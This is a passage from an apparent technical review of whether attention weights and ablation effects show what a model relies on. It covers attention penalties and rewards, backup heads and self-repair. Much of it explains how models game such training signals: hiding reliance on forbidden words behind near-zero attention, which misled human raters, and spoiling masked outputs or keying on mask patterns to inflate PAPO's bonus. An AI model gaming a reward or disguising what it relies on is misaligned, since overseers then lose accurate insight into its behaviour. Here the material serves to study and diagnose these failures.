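where s is the total attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when s is zero and grows without limit as s approaches one.

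In the first task, the network identified a person's gender from a biography. Pruthi and colleagues had labelled each biography by its pronouns, and those pronouns were the forbidden words. In the second, the network distinguished surgeons from other physicians in data where gender was a useful clue, and words indicating gender were forbidden. In the third, it judged a film review that came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden. The table compares an LSTM with BERT, an early transformer from Google. For BERT, the attention figures are averages over heads.

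| Task | Model | Accuracy without the forbidden words (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Ordinary attention to them (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Attention with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | LSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | below 0.001 |
| Occupation | LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | below 0.01 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | below 0.001 |
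| Film review | LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Film review | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | below 0.001 |

In every row, attention to the forbidden words fell almost to zero while accuracy stayed above what the model could reach without them, so the models must still have been using those words. Only the LSTM on film reviews lost much accuracy, possibly because it had too few parameters to satisfy both terms of the loss.

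Pruthi and colleagues found that models got around the penalty in two ways. The LSTM moved information about the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. It still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly when the researchers set all remaining attention to the pronouns to zero after training. A simpler network could not move information between positions before attention, so its vectors for the pronouns grew instead, which made up for their tiny weights. In the earlier example, the weight on "dull" could fall from 0.3 to 0.003 while its value grew from −4 to −400, leaving its contribution at −1.2. The simpler network's accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers removed its remaining attention to the pronouns.

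The altered weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at occupation predictions with the most heavily weighted words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary LSTM's predictions and none of the penalised LSTM's, although both models used gender and were about 96% accurate.

The gender task gave the models little reason to stop using pronouns, since accuracy without them was at most about 73%. But the occupation models also kept using gender when ignoring it would have lowered accuracy by only two or three percentage points. The experiment tested a penalty on attention, and a reward might work differently. But a reward could have a similar loophole, because a model can increase it by putting more attention weight on an image patch whose vector is close to zero, which hardly affects the output.

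### Learning which heads to trust

The usual way to turn a transformer's attention into a single score is to average it over all heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging works well for some models and badly for others. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head put most of its weight on the lengths of the kicker's three field goals. Two others gave more weight to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

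Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), therefore learns how far to trust each head. The score of a source, such as a word or sentence, is

score(source) = Σ θ_h · a_h(source)

where a_h is the attention that head h gives the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ_h is the head's learned coefficient. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablate a random half of the tokens in the context and measure how this changes the probability of the model's original response. They repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict the measured changes. This takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response afterwards takes less than half the time of a single pass, whereas comparable methods that measure ablation effects afresh need at least 32 passes.

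AT2 predicted ablation effects about as well as those slower methods on Phi-3.5-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including on kinds of text it was not fitted to. It also identified which parts of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's written reasoning most affected the final answer. Plain averaging did much worse on Phi-3.5-mini. Attention thus contains a good deal of information about what an ablation would do, but using it requires first finding out which heads to read.

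The coefficients can be no more reliable than the ablations they are fitted to. Removing half of a text's tokens leaves an odd input, and any spoofing in the measured effects carries over to the coefficients. The coefficients also describe the model only as it was when they were fitted. Training broke the link between attention weight and influence in Pruthi and colleagues' LSTM, so a developer who rewarded a high AT2 score would need to refit the coefficients as the model changed. AT2 is better suited to checking a model with little compute when attention is not a training target.

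### Rewarding attention to images

Two methods from 2026 train models that accept images with rewards for attention. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) addresses cases in which a model reads a diagram correctly but contradicts the reading later. Before reinforcement learning, the method adds a special marker before the response and trains the marker's attention to focus on the relevant parts of the image. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, draws boxes around those parts. If s is the share of attention inside the boxes, the added loss is

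−0.8 · ln s − 0.2 · ln(1 − s)

which is lowest when s is 0.8. With a target of zero instead of 0.8, this would be exactly Pruthi and colleagues' penalty. It therefore trains the same kind of quantity, in the opposite direction.

The reinforcement learning stage combines attention with ablation. As in VPPO, the training software hides part of the image, here the boxed regions, and counts the tokens whose predictions change most as dependent on the image. It then divides these tokens' average attention to the image by that of the remaining tokens. A response earns the attention reward if this ratio exceeds 2 and the final answer is correct.

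These rules limit how much a model can game the reward. A wrong answer gets no attention reward, and a ratio of 10 gets no more than a ratio of 2.1, so there is no incentive to keep raising it. *Faithful-MR1* also computes a separate advantage for attention and gives it a weight of only 0.1 or 0.3. A model can still game the reward by making the other tokens attend less to the image, which raises the ratio.

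*Faithful-MR1* compares methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B using the same 19,200 training examples. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 47.9% with GRPO, 49.5% with VPPO and 51.3% with the full method. Adding the marker and the extra supervised training to GRPO raised its average to 49.2%, so the attention reward accounts for the remaining 2.1 points of the full method's gain. On the 3-billion-parameter version, the averages were 39.6% with GRPO, 40.8% with VPPO and 43.9% with the full method.

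The DynaMath benchmark presents ten visual variants of every problem and counts the problem as solved only if the model answers all ten correctly. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 22.2% with GRPO, 24.2% after the marker training and 26.8% with the attention reward. This is better evidence of reliance than a masking test, since the images are undamaged and the answer has to follow them. But a model that simply became better at mathematics would also improve. Dividing the all-ten score by average accuracy partly corrects for this. On the smaller model, that ratio rose slightly, from 36.1% to 37.7%, with an attention weight of 0.1, but fell below 36.1% with a weight of 1, so too high a weight made the answers less consistent.

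*GRIT* (Cho, Bae et al., 2026) starts from the opposite kind of error, a correct answer whose reasoning misreads the image. In a sample of 600 correct responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 35.3% of those to questions requiring multi-step reasoning about text-heavy images contained a misreading. The rate was between 4.7% and 14.0% for the other three question types. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the misread tokens along with the rest of the response. On average, attention to the image was weaker and more spread out for these tokens than for correctly read ones.

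GRIT uses this pattern without ablation. Cho and colleagues first select the five heads whose focus on the image moves most from token to token. In each correct response, they take the half of the tokens with the least attention to the image, then select the half of those with the most spread-out attention. These tokens, up to a quarter of the response, do not contribute to the update. Mathematical operators, punctuation and formatting tags are exempt. GRIT also adds a reward between 0 and 1 for strong, concentrated attention to the image, again only if the answer is correct. Unlike the reward in *Faithful-MR1*, it has no threshold, so a response always earns more by scoring higher than the others in its group.

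The table shows accuracy on OCR-Reasoning, a test of reasoning about text in images, and on GRIT-Bench, which Cho and colleagues built by turning text-based questions into images.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OCR-Reasoning (%) | GRIT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 66.0 |
| DAPO | 19.6 | 64.7 |
| DAPO, skipping random tokens | 19.5 | 62.4 |
| DAPO, skipping the tokens GRIT would keep | 17.5 | 59.0 |
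| DAPO, skipping the tokens GRIT selects | 24.0 | 74.9 |
| GRIT with the attention reward | 25.5 | 77.7 |

Skipping random tokens did not help, so the attention weights must have identified tokens worth skipping. The reversed version is a weaker control because it skips about three quarters of the tokens instead of one quarter. Most of the gain came from filtering the update, and the attention reward added only 1.5 and 2.8 points. This fits the earlier evidence for using a measurement to weight updates rather than maximising the measurement itself.

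The filter is crude because it skips a similar share of tokens in every correct response, although most of these responses contain no misreading. Cho and colleagues describe it as approximate, and skipping a token only means that it isn't reinforced in that update. They also had GPT-5 mini compare the models' reasoning with the original text behind each image in GRIT-Bench. The fidelity score was 77.6% before training, 75.3% after DAPO and 83.5% after GRIT. The GRIT-trained model therefore described the images more accurately, but the score covers only what it wrote, and a model can state a fact correctly without using it.

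### Blocking attention instead of reading it

An attention weight measures how strongly a head attends to a token. Blocking attention changes that weight and recomputes everything after it, so the result also reflects the size of the value vector and its effect on later layers. Blocking is therefore a better test of influence, but it can produce activations unlike those that occurred in training.

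In the original version of the example review, "Truly dull film", the word "film" contributes only −0.06 to an output of −1.26. If a researcher blocks "film", the softmax divides its weight of 0.6 between the other words. The weight on "dull" rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and the output more than doubles to −3.0, even though "film" contributed almost nothing. Leaving the other weights unchanged would avoid this but shrink the combined vector. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights because such shrinkage never occurs in training.

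In almost every text, transformers give a lot of attention to a token that carries no meaningful information. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to put its weight somewhere. That weight usually goes to the first token, which marks the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from the last token of its prompts in six language models of about 7 billion parameters. On average, the first token and the last token itself together received between 63.9% and 79.5% of the weight.

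Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other words. Blocking the first token makes each of the other weights ten times as large, so a head that had added almost nothing to the model's state now adds a large vector. Later layers have probably never received anything like it. The output would change a lot even though the block removed no information about the text, so the change would be almost entirely spoofing. Blocking an ordinary word with a weight of 0.02 has no such effect, because the other weights rise by only about 2%.

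Zhou and colleagues therefore block the head's attention to every token except the first and the current one. The head can no longer bring in information from the rest of the text, but it can still put its surplus weight on the first token, as it usually does. This is the same operation as attention knockout applied to every other position, but the two open tokens are meant to keep the model in a reasonably normal state.

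Zhou and colleagues applied the method to prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether the model preferred a correct answer, such as "dog", to an incorrect one, such as "frog". Blocking attention from a chosen layer onward raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These results are for the best starting layer in each model, so they may be slightly optimistic. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such improvements. They conclude that late attention layers promote the word most associated with "amphibian" and override earlier processing of "not".

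The result also depends on which layers are blocked. AT2 blocks attention to the ablated tokens in every layer and head, so their information never reaches another position. If the block starts halfway through the network, an unchanged output may only mean that earlier layers had already moved the source's information to other positions.

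## Whether a part that can be removed without harm was unused

In the earlier example of a photograph of the Colosseum with the caption "Rome", suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 if it has the photograph, the caption or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. Hiding either source alone leaves the probability at 0.9, while hiding both lowers it by 0.8.

### One cue in two places

For comparison, a second model uses only the caption, and a third requires both the caption and the photograph. All three models give "Rome" a probability of 0.9 with both sources and 0.1 with neither. The table shows how far the probability falls when sources are removed, and its last row gives the photograph's Shapley value.

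| Measurement | Either source is enough | Only the caption matters | Both sources are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hide the caption | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hide both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hide the photograph when the caption is already hidden | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the photograph | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, to documents retrieved for a language model. The paper defines it as the average amount a source adds across every order in which the sources could arrive. If either source is enough on its own, the photograph adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

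Hiding only the photograph can't distinguish a model that ignores it from one that can use either the photograph or the caption. Hiding both gives 0.8 for all three models. The Shapley value detects the redundant photograph but gives it the same score as an indispensable one. A better replacement value, such as the one in optimal ablation, wouldn't help, because the caption would still supply the answer.

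Some researchers want redundant sources to score zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each passage in a prompt by how much information it adds about the output beyond the rest of the prompt. They argue that if two people tell a traveller to turn left, the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But their formula gives exact duplicates zero each, so neither person gets any credit. They also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the other scores unchanged, which is false if the new passage copies one that had a positive score, because both would then score zero. Their score can reveal repetition, but like hiding one source at a time, it can't show whether the model used a duplicated source.

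### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found redundancy inside GPT-2-small. Their prompts, like Li and Janson's, mention two people and leave the model to name the one who receives something. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, which are their scores before the softmax. Mean-ablating all three name movers at once lowered this difference by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. Before the ablation, four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names, and two mainly copied the wrong one.

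*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. On its prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response had offset about two thirds of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

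A backup head that is dormant in the full state contributes nothing to the output, so its ablation effect of zero is correct. Ablation is misleading for the name movers, which produce the output but appear almost dispensable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless head can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the full state.

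### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They resample-ablated each attention layer and multilayer perceptron in turn and compared its direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the most likely token, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls once the ablation has also changed the outputs of later layers.

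"The Hydra Effect" found that the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation might also disrupt later layers. When they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

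Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on general text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They resample-ablated heads in models from several families, using a million tokens for the Pythia models and the smaller GPT-2 models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

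Part of the repair came from normalisation. Before producing its output, a transformer divides its final state by a measure of that state's size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the others' shrinks the state, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

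Another part came from neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by 0.3. The small effect is accurate here, because the head's net contribution was 0.3. Normalisation and backups, by contrast, make a component look less important than it was.

### Backup or counterweight

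In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair is the release of counterweights that were already active. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement. A backup should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion at every step.

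Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those worked against the signal. So did seven of the ten heads they could test on the GPT-2 name task. However, they chose the components in the four larger models for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", and their test can't distinguish a proportional response from other smooth curves. A gradual response also doesn't rule out redundancy, since a head that does more as the name movers do less still protects the answer when they fail.

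Components often counteract each other even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of the seven model families studied. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A small ablation effect may therefore mean that another component can replace the removed part, that another component was offsetting its output, or that the model wasn't using it. The size of the effect alone isn't enough to tell which.

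### Larger models repair less

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the same name task. For each model, they estimated the net reduction in logits when ablating name-copying heads removes 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model compensated for slightly more than the full 0.5 logits, while in the largest a reduction of 0.38 remained. One reason is that the smallest model suppressed the correct name much more strongly before ablation, by 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest, and this suppression could weaken afterward.

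On this task, then, ablation effects understate a component's contribution less in larger models. But larger models still have backups. In a test with somewhat heavier damage, preventing the 12-billion-parameter model's backup heads from responding raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. It took one head to account for 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the largest, so testing heads in pairs would probably miss much of the redundancy.

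*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found no compact backup for the circuit that handles animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in any of four models. After removing the circuit, it repeated the search on the remaining connections and recovered almost none of the behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. It might also have missed two backups that could each replace the circuit, because removing either one would leave the other in place, as with the photograph and the caption.

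### What a penalty does to a spare route

A masked-state penalty treats redundant information as if it were unused. Suppose a diagram gives the value of an angle twice, once beside the drawing and once in a table. One model reads both places, and another reads only the label beside the drawing. There are two possible answers, and each model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 if it can see the angle and 0.1 if it can't.

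If each statement of the angle fits in one image patch, PAPO's 60% mask hides the angle about 36% of the time from the model that reads both places, and 60% of the time from the model that reads only one. Each time the angle is hidden, the KL divergence is 1.76 nats, so the average divergence is 0.63 nats for the first model and 1.05 for the second. The penalty therefore favours the second model, even though it has learned nothing more about the diagram and fails whenever the label is smudged. If the training images are clear, both models earn the same task reward, so nothing offsets this advantage.

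This conclusion follows from the form of the loss. None of the self-repair studies trained a model on ablation effects, so how often such training removes a spare route is unknown. A developer may even want the model to lose one, because a model that stops using the caption will follow the photograph when the two disagree. However, it will do worse on blurred photographs.

Counterfactual importance weighting has a milder version of the problem. Suppose a written solution calculates a total and then checks it by another method. Masking either calculation leaves the total visible in the other, so both may get a low weight. A good check repeats a result on purpose, so this method would reinforce it less than a calculation that nothing else confirms.

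Dropout encourages redundancy, whereas the penalty discourages it. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training while still requiring the correct answer, and related methods skip whole layers or hide parts of the input. If the 60% mask were used this way, the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct answer) would average 0.90 for the model that reads both places and 1.42 for the model that reads one. Training would therefore favour the model that reads both, which the penalty marks down. A model trained this way can use the image fully and still show a small ablation effect.

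Models trained without dropout can still develop redundancy. Wang, Variengien and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced GPT-2's backup heads, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2026 theoretical result that may explain this. When data is hierarchical, gradient descent tends to spread predictive power over several components, so others can compensate when one is ablated.

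### Removing several parts at once

The natural response is to ablate parts together. This is easy for two sources, because hiding the photograph with and without the caption distinguishes all three models in the table. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a similar pair of tests for circuits. They remove each connection from a normal run and also restore it in a corrupted run. Together, the tests cover both of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. Running both multiplies the computation by a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the network.

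Removing and restoring parts one at a time can still miss parts that work in combination. Suppose an answer needs either A and B together or C and D together. Removing any one of the four from a normal run doesn't change the answer, because the other pair is intact. Restoring any one in a fully corrupted run doesn't change it either, because the other part of its pair is still corrupted. Restoration also has a practical problem when the question is about an image, since hiding the text would hide the question.

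Random ablation detects many simple cases of redundancy. If each part is removed independently with probability one half, both copies of a fact stored in two parts disappear in a quarter of the trials, but all copies of a fact stored in five parts disappear in only about 3%. PAPO's random masks work this way within an image, but they never hide the text, so they can't detect redundancy between the image and the text.

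The ranking in *Conditional Co-Ablation* takes less computation because it always removes the same known set of heads, so the amount grows only in proportion to the number of other heads tested. The heads it selected also completed circuits better than randomly chosen heads did in eight models other than GPT-2. But the method depends on being given the right starting set. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, it identified GPT-2's backup heads no better than chance.

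A guarantee would require testing every combination of parts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. Random joint ablations test only some of them and can miss serious gaps. Wang, Variengien and colleagues' full circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets. When they removed random subsets and whole classes of heads, the circuit responded much as the full model did, which suggested that it was complete. A targeted search then found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

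Training would require testing combinations of spans for every response. Counterfactual importance weighting masks at most ten spans in a solution, and ten spans have 1,023 possible combinations. Testing them all would take about a hundred times as many extra passes as masking the spans one at a time. Many combinations would also remove most of the reasoning and leave the model in a state even less like normal use than a single mask does.

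## How a penalty can be satisfied without reliance

A masked-state penalty rewards a large difference between the full and masked outputs. A model can increase that difference by improving its answer in the full state or by worsening its answer in the masked state, and worsening the masked answer can increase it much more.

### Spoiling the masked answer

In the Colosseum example, the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 in the full state and 0.6 in the masked state, a KL divergence of 0.23 nats. If training perfected the full-state answer, the divergence would rise to ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, and then stop. If training left that answer alone and lowered the masked probability of "Rome" to 0.1, the divergence would be 1.76 nats. At 0.01 it would be 3.82, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. (Switching to a confident "Paris" in the full state would give 0.92 nats, but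 the task reward discourages that.)

The gradient also favours the masked side from the start. A network outputs logits, so it makes sense to compare equal changes in the log-odds of "Rome", ln(p/(1 − p)). If p is the full-state probability and q the masked one, the divergence grows at these rates:

raising the full log-odds: p(1 − p) · [ ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) ]

lowering the masked log-odds: p − q

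When the answer has probability 0.9 with the full state and 0.6 with the ablated state, raising the full-state logit increases the KL divergence by 0.16 nats per unit, while lowering the ablated logit increases it by 0.30. If the full-state probability rises to 0.99, the rates become 0.04 and 0.39. Per percentage point of probability, raising the full-state probability increases the divergence more, but an answer that is nearly perfect has few percentage points left to gain.

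A confidently wrong masked answer is not what developers want. A model that relies on the photograph and has nothing else to go on should be unsure without it. Suppose half the training photographs show the Colosseum and half show the Louvre, and the model gives the right city a probability of 0.9 each time. If the mask hides the photograph completely, the model can't tell the two cases apart and has to give the same masked answer in both. The average divergence then splits exactly into two terms:

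average D(full, masked) = average D(full, m) + D(m, masked)

Here m is the average of the full-state outputs, which is 0.5 for each city. The first term measures how much the photograph changes the answer. The second measures how far the masked output is from the best guess available without the photograph. When the two match, the second term is zero and the average divergence is 0.37 nats, its minimum for this full-state behaviour. The penalty therefore rewards any departure of the masked output from appropriate uncertainty.

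A model that always gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 when the photograph is removed gets an average of 1.98 nats. A model that instead writes something irrelevant, leaving 0.01 for each city, gets 4.28 nats without favoring either city. With two possible answers, the first term can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the second has no upper limit, and a model can increase it without using the photograph.

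### What PAPO's published formula rewards

PAPO's bonus favours spoiling even more strongly if the software follows the published formula, K = r − 1 − ln r, with r as the full-state probability divided by the masked one. The model samples its tokens in the full state, so the average of K is

average K = χ²(full, masked) − D(full, masked)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ p²/q − 1. As the masked probability q shrinks, the chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to 1/q, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/q.

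| "Rome" in the full state | "Rome" in the masked state | KL divergence (nats) | Average K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.76 | 5.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.82 | 76.2 |

Perfecting the full-state answer adds almost nothing to K, while lowering the masked probability to 0.01 multiplies it by about 500.

Whether the loss can directly change the masked output depends on a software setting. MikeWangWZHL (2025) explains in *PAPO*, the released code's repository, that by default the software does not recompute the masked log-probabilities during the update. It treats them as fixed numbers, so the loss cannot lower them directly. Users can turn recomputation on to include them in the gradient. MikeWangWZHL found that the choice made no significant difference to performance, but neither the repository's notes nor the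 paper states which setting produced the published results. The benchmarks use undamaged images, so this finding doesn't rule out spoiling when recomputation is on.

Even with the masked output fixed, the published formula has a loophole. Differentiating K shows that the bonus adds λ(r − 1) to each token's advantage, whether the response is right or wrong. If a token has a probability of 0.9 in the full state and 0.01 in the masked state, r is 90, and at λ = 0.02 the bonus adds 1.78. Advantages are usually around 1 in size, because GRPO divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A token in a wrong response with an advantage of −1 would therefore have +0.78, and training would reinforce it. If r were the usual ratio, masked over full, the bonus would add λ(1 − r), which can't exceed 0.02.

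A model can also earn the bonus by mentioning image details that it never uses to reach its answer. Suppose a geometry solution names the colours of twenty lines in the diagram, and without the image eight colours are equally likely for each line. Each correct colour contributes ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. In a solution of 200 tokens, the colours add 0.21 nats to the average per token. A yes-or-no answer that depends entirely on the image adds at most 0.69 nats in total, or about 0.003 per token. The model does use the image to name the colours, but its answer may not depend on them.

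### How PAPO collapsed

Wang and colleagues observed a failure they describe as the model hacking the perception term. When they raised λ from 0.02 to 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 34.38%, compared with 47.92% for plain GRPO. Accuracy fell more on general tasks (from 51.89% to 31.24%) than on vision-dependent ones (from 42.97% to 38.31%).

Larger models were more sensitive. Without extra regularisation, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02, the value that worked best for the smaller model. Blackening the whole image instead of 60% of it hastened the collapse.

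Collapsed models put unrelated tokens in their responses. In an example on the project page *PAPO* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the model has to find the remaining side of a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 5 and one side of 2. The correct answer is √21. The collapsed model treated the unknown side as the hypotenuse and got √29, then wrote many lines of typesetting code for fonts and coloured boxes. When GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely responses related to their questions, the collapsed 7-billion-parameter model scored about 18% lower than a GRPO model. The divergence between the full and masked states also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token.

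The collapsed model failed on undamaged images, so anyone who checked its responses would have noticed, unlike in the Colosseum example, where the full-state answer stays as good as before. The published formula would produce the strange tokens and high variance if a few tokens had enormous ratios and training reinforced them even in wrong answers, but no experiment tests that explanation. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of an upper limit on the divergence, which is compatible with it.

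They list several warning signs, including a falling training reward, rising output entropy in both states, and a growing share of tokens that exceed GRPO's upper clipping threshold. Once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value when the model wrote the response, clipping stops the task reward from pushing it further. In the published objective, clipping applies only to the task reward, so the perception term can keep pushing the probability past that point.

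The other sign is a "drastic decrease" in the perception term, which is surprising because the model is supposedly driving that term too high. The decrease makes sense if the reported quantity is a loss, defined as the negative of the divergence.

### What the regularisers changed

Wang and colleagues tried four ways of preventing the collapse in the 7-billion-parameter model at λ = 0.02. Plain GRPO scored 58.78%.

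| Added to PAPO | Effect on the collapse | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the original model | Prevented it | 60.42 |
| Entropy term for the full state | Prevented it | 61.12 |
| Entropy term for the masked state | Delayed it | – |
| Both entropy terms | Prevented it | 61.66 |

Even together, the two entropy regularisation terms did not stop the collapse at λ = 0.04. They also failed at λ = 0.02 when the researchers removed the penalty for drift, so the researchers recommend λ = 0.01 without that penalty.

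A developer who looked only at benchmark scores might also miss a collapse. With both entropy terms at a weight of 0.01, the model collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.35%, slightly above GRPO. It scored 92.5% on the counting test, higher than the best stable model's 89.8%.

The masked entropy term discourages spoiling once its sign is corrected. The paper calculates the term from the log-probability, in the masked state, of the response that the model wrote in the full state. It prints the log-probability without a minus sign, although keeping the entropy low requires one. With the minus sign, the average is a cross-entropy, which is large when the masked state gives that response a low probability. A true entropy penalty would make things worse, because it would favour a confident masked output whether or not it was right. Giving "Paris" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy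 of only 0.06 nats, while an even split between the cities has 0.69.

In the Colosseum example, lowering the masked probability of "Rome" from 0.6 to 0.01 raises the KL divergence and the cross-entropy by 3.59 nats each. The best 7-billion-parameter GRPO run used λ = 0.02 and an entropy weight of 0.05. At those values the bonus for spoiling is 0.07 and the penalty is 0.18, so spoiling lowers the net reward. An entropy weight below λ would leave a net incentive to spoil. The run with a weight of 0.01 did collapse, while the runs at 0.03 and 0.05 did not.

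The other experiments fit this account less well. The masked term alone should remove the incentive, but it only delayed the collapse, while the full-state term prevented the collapse without acting on the masked output. Spoiling therefore can't be the whole explanation. The account also depends on implementation details. If K follows the published formula, the bonus for the same change is 1.52, far more than the penalty. If the masked log-probabilities are fixed, the masked term has no gradient and no effect, so the half-point gain from adding it must come from chance or an undocumented difference between the runs.

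Hugging Face's *PAPO Trainer*, another implementation of PAPO, in the training library TRL, describes the masked term as serving the opposite purpose, which is to encourage uncertain predictions on masked images. Uncertainty between plausible answers would be appropriate, but entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, which is another way of spoiling the output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an even spread would raise the divergence in the Colosseum example to 11.2 nats.

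Hugging Face also sets λ to 0.1 by default, two and a half times the value at which the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed, and sets the penalty for drift to zero. The default mask hides only 30% of the image, which should make the divergence smaller, so the two values of λ aren't directly comparable. Still, these defaults are well outside the settings that Wang and colleagues found to be stable.

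### The mask as a cue

To spoil only the masked output, a model has to recognise that part of its input is missing. PAPO's masks make this easy. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 256 patches of the size PAPO blackens. At a masking rate of 60%, PAPO blackens 154 of them on average and almost never fewer than 100. Ordinary photographs and diagrams hardly ever contain 100 black squares of identical size aligned to a grid, so a model could treat any image that does as masked and almost never be wrong.

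A model could read the caption "Rome" and give the answer "Rome" a probability of 0.9 without using what the photograph shows, then write something irrelevant when it detects the black squares. PAPO would give this model a large bonus, although swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre would not change its answer. The only fact the model uses about the image is whether someone has blackened it. If the masked output contributes to the gradient, training can directly strengthen this response to the squares. Otherwise the response could arise only as a side effect of other changes to the shared parameters, which is less likely.

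An entirely black image is an even simpler cue because it is the same every time. This may be one reason full blackening led to faster collapse.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* changes the attention mask in the second pass so that the response can't attend to the image's tokens, and rejects replacing the image with a blank one or removing its tokens. Masking avoids blackened images, but the model may still be able to recognise when the image is masked, since it never otherwise receives a question about an image without any information from the image's positions.

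One experiment bears indirectly on this problem. Wang and colleagues added pictures of random noise to text-only questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 39.3% after GRPO and 40.7% after PAPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% and 50.6%, respectively. PAPO therefore did not make the models fail whenever an image was useless. But random noise looks nothing like the mask's grid of black squares, so a model that had learned to react to the mask could also pass this test.

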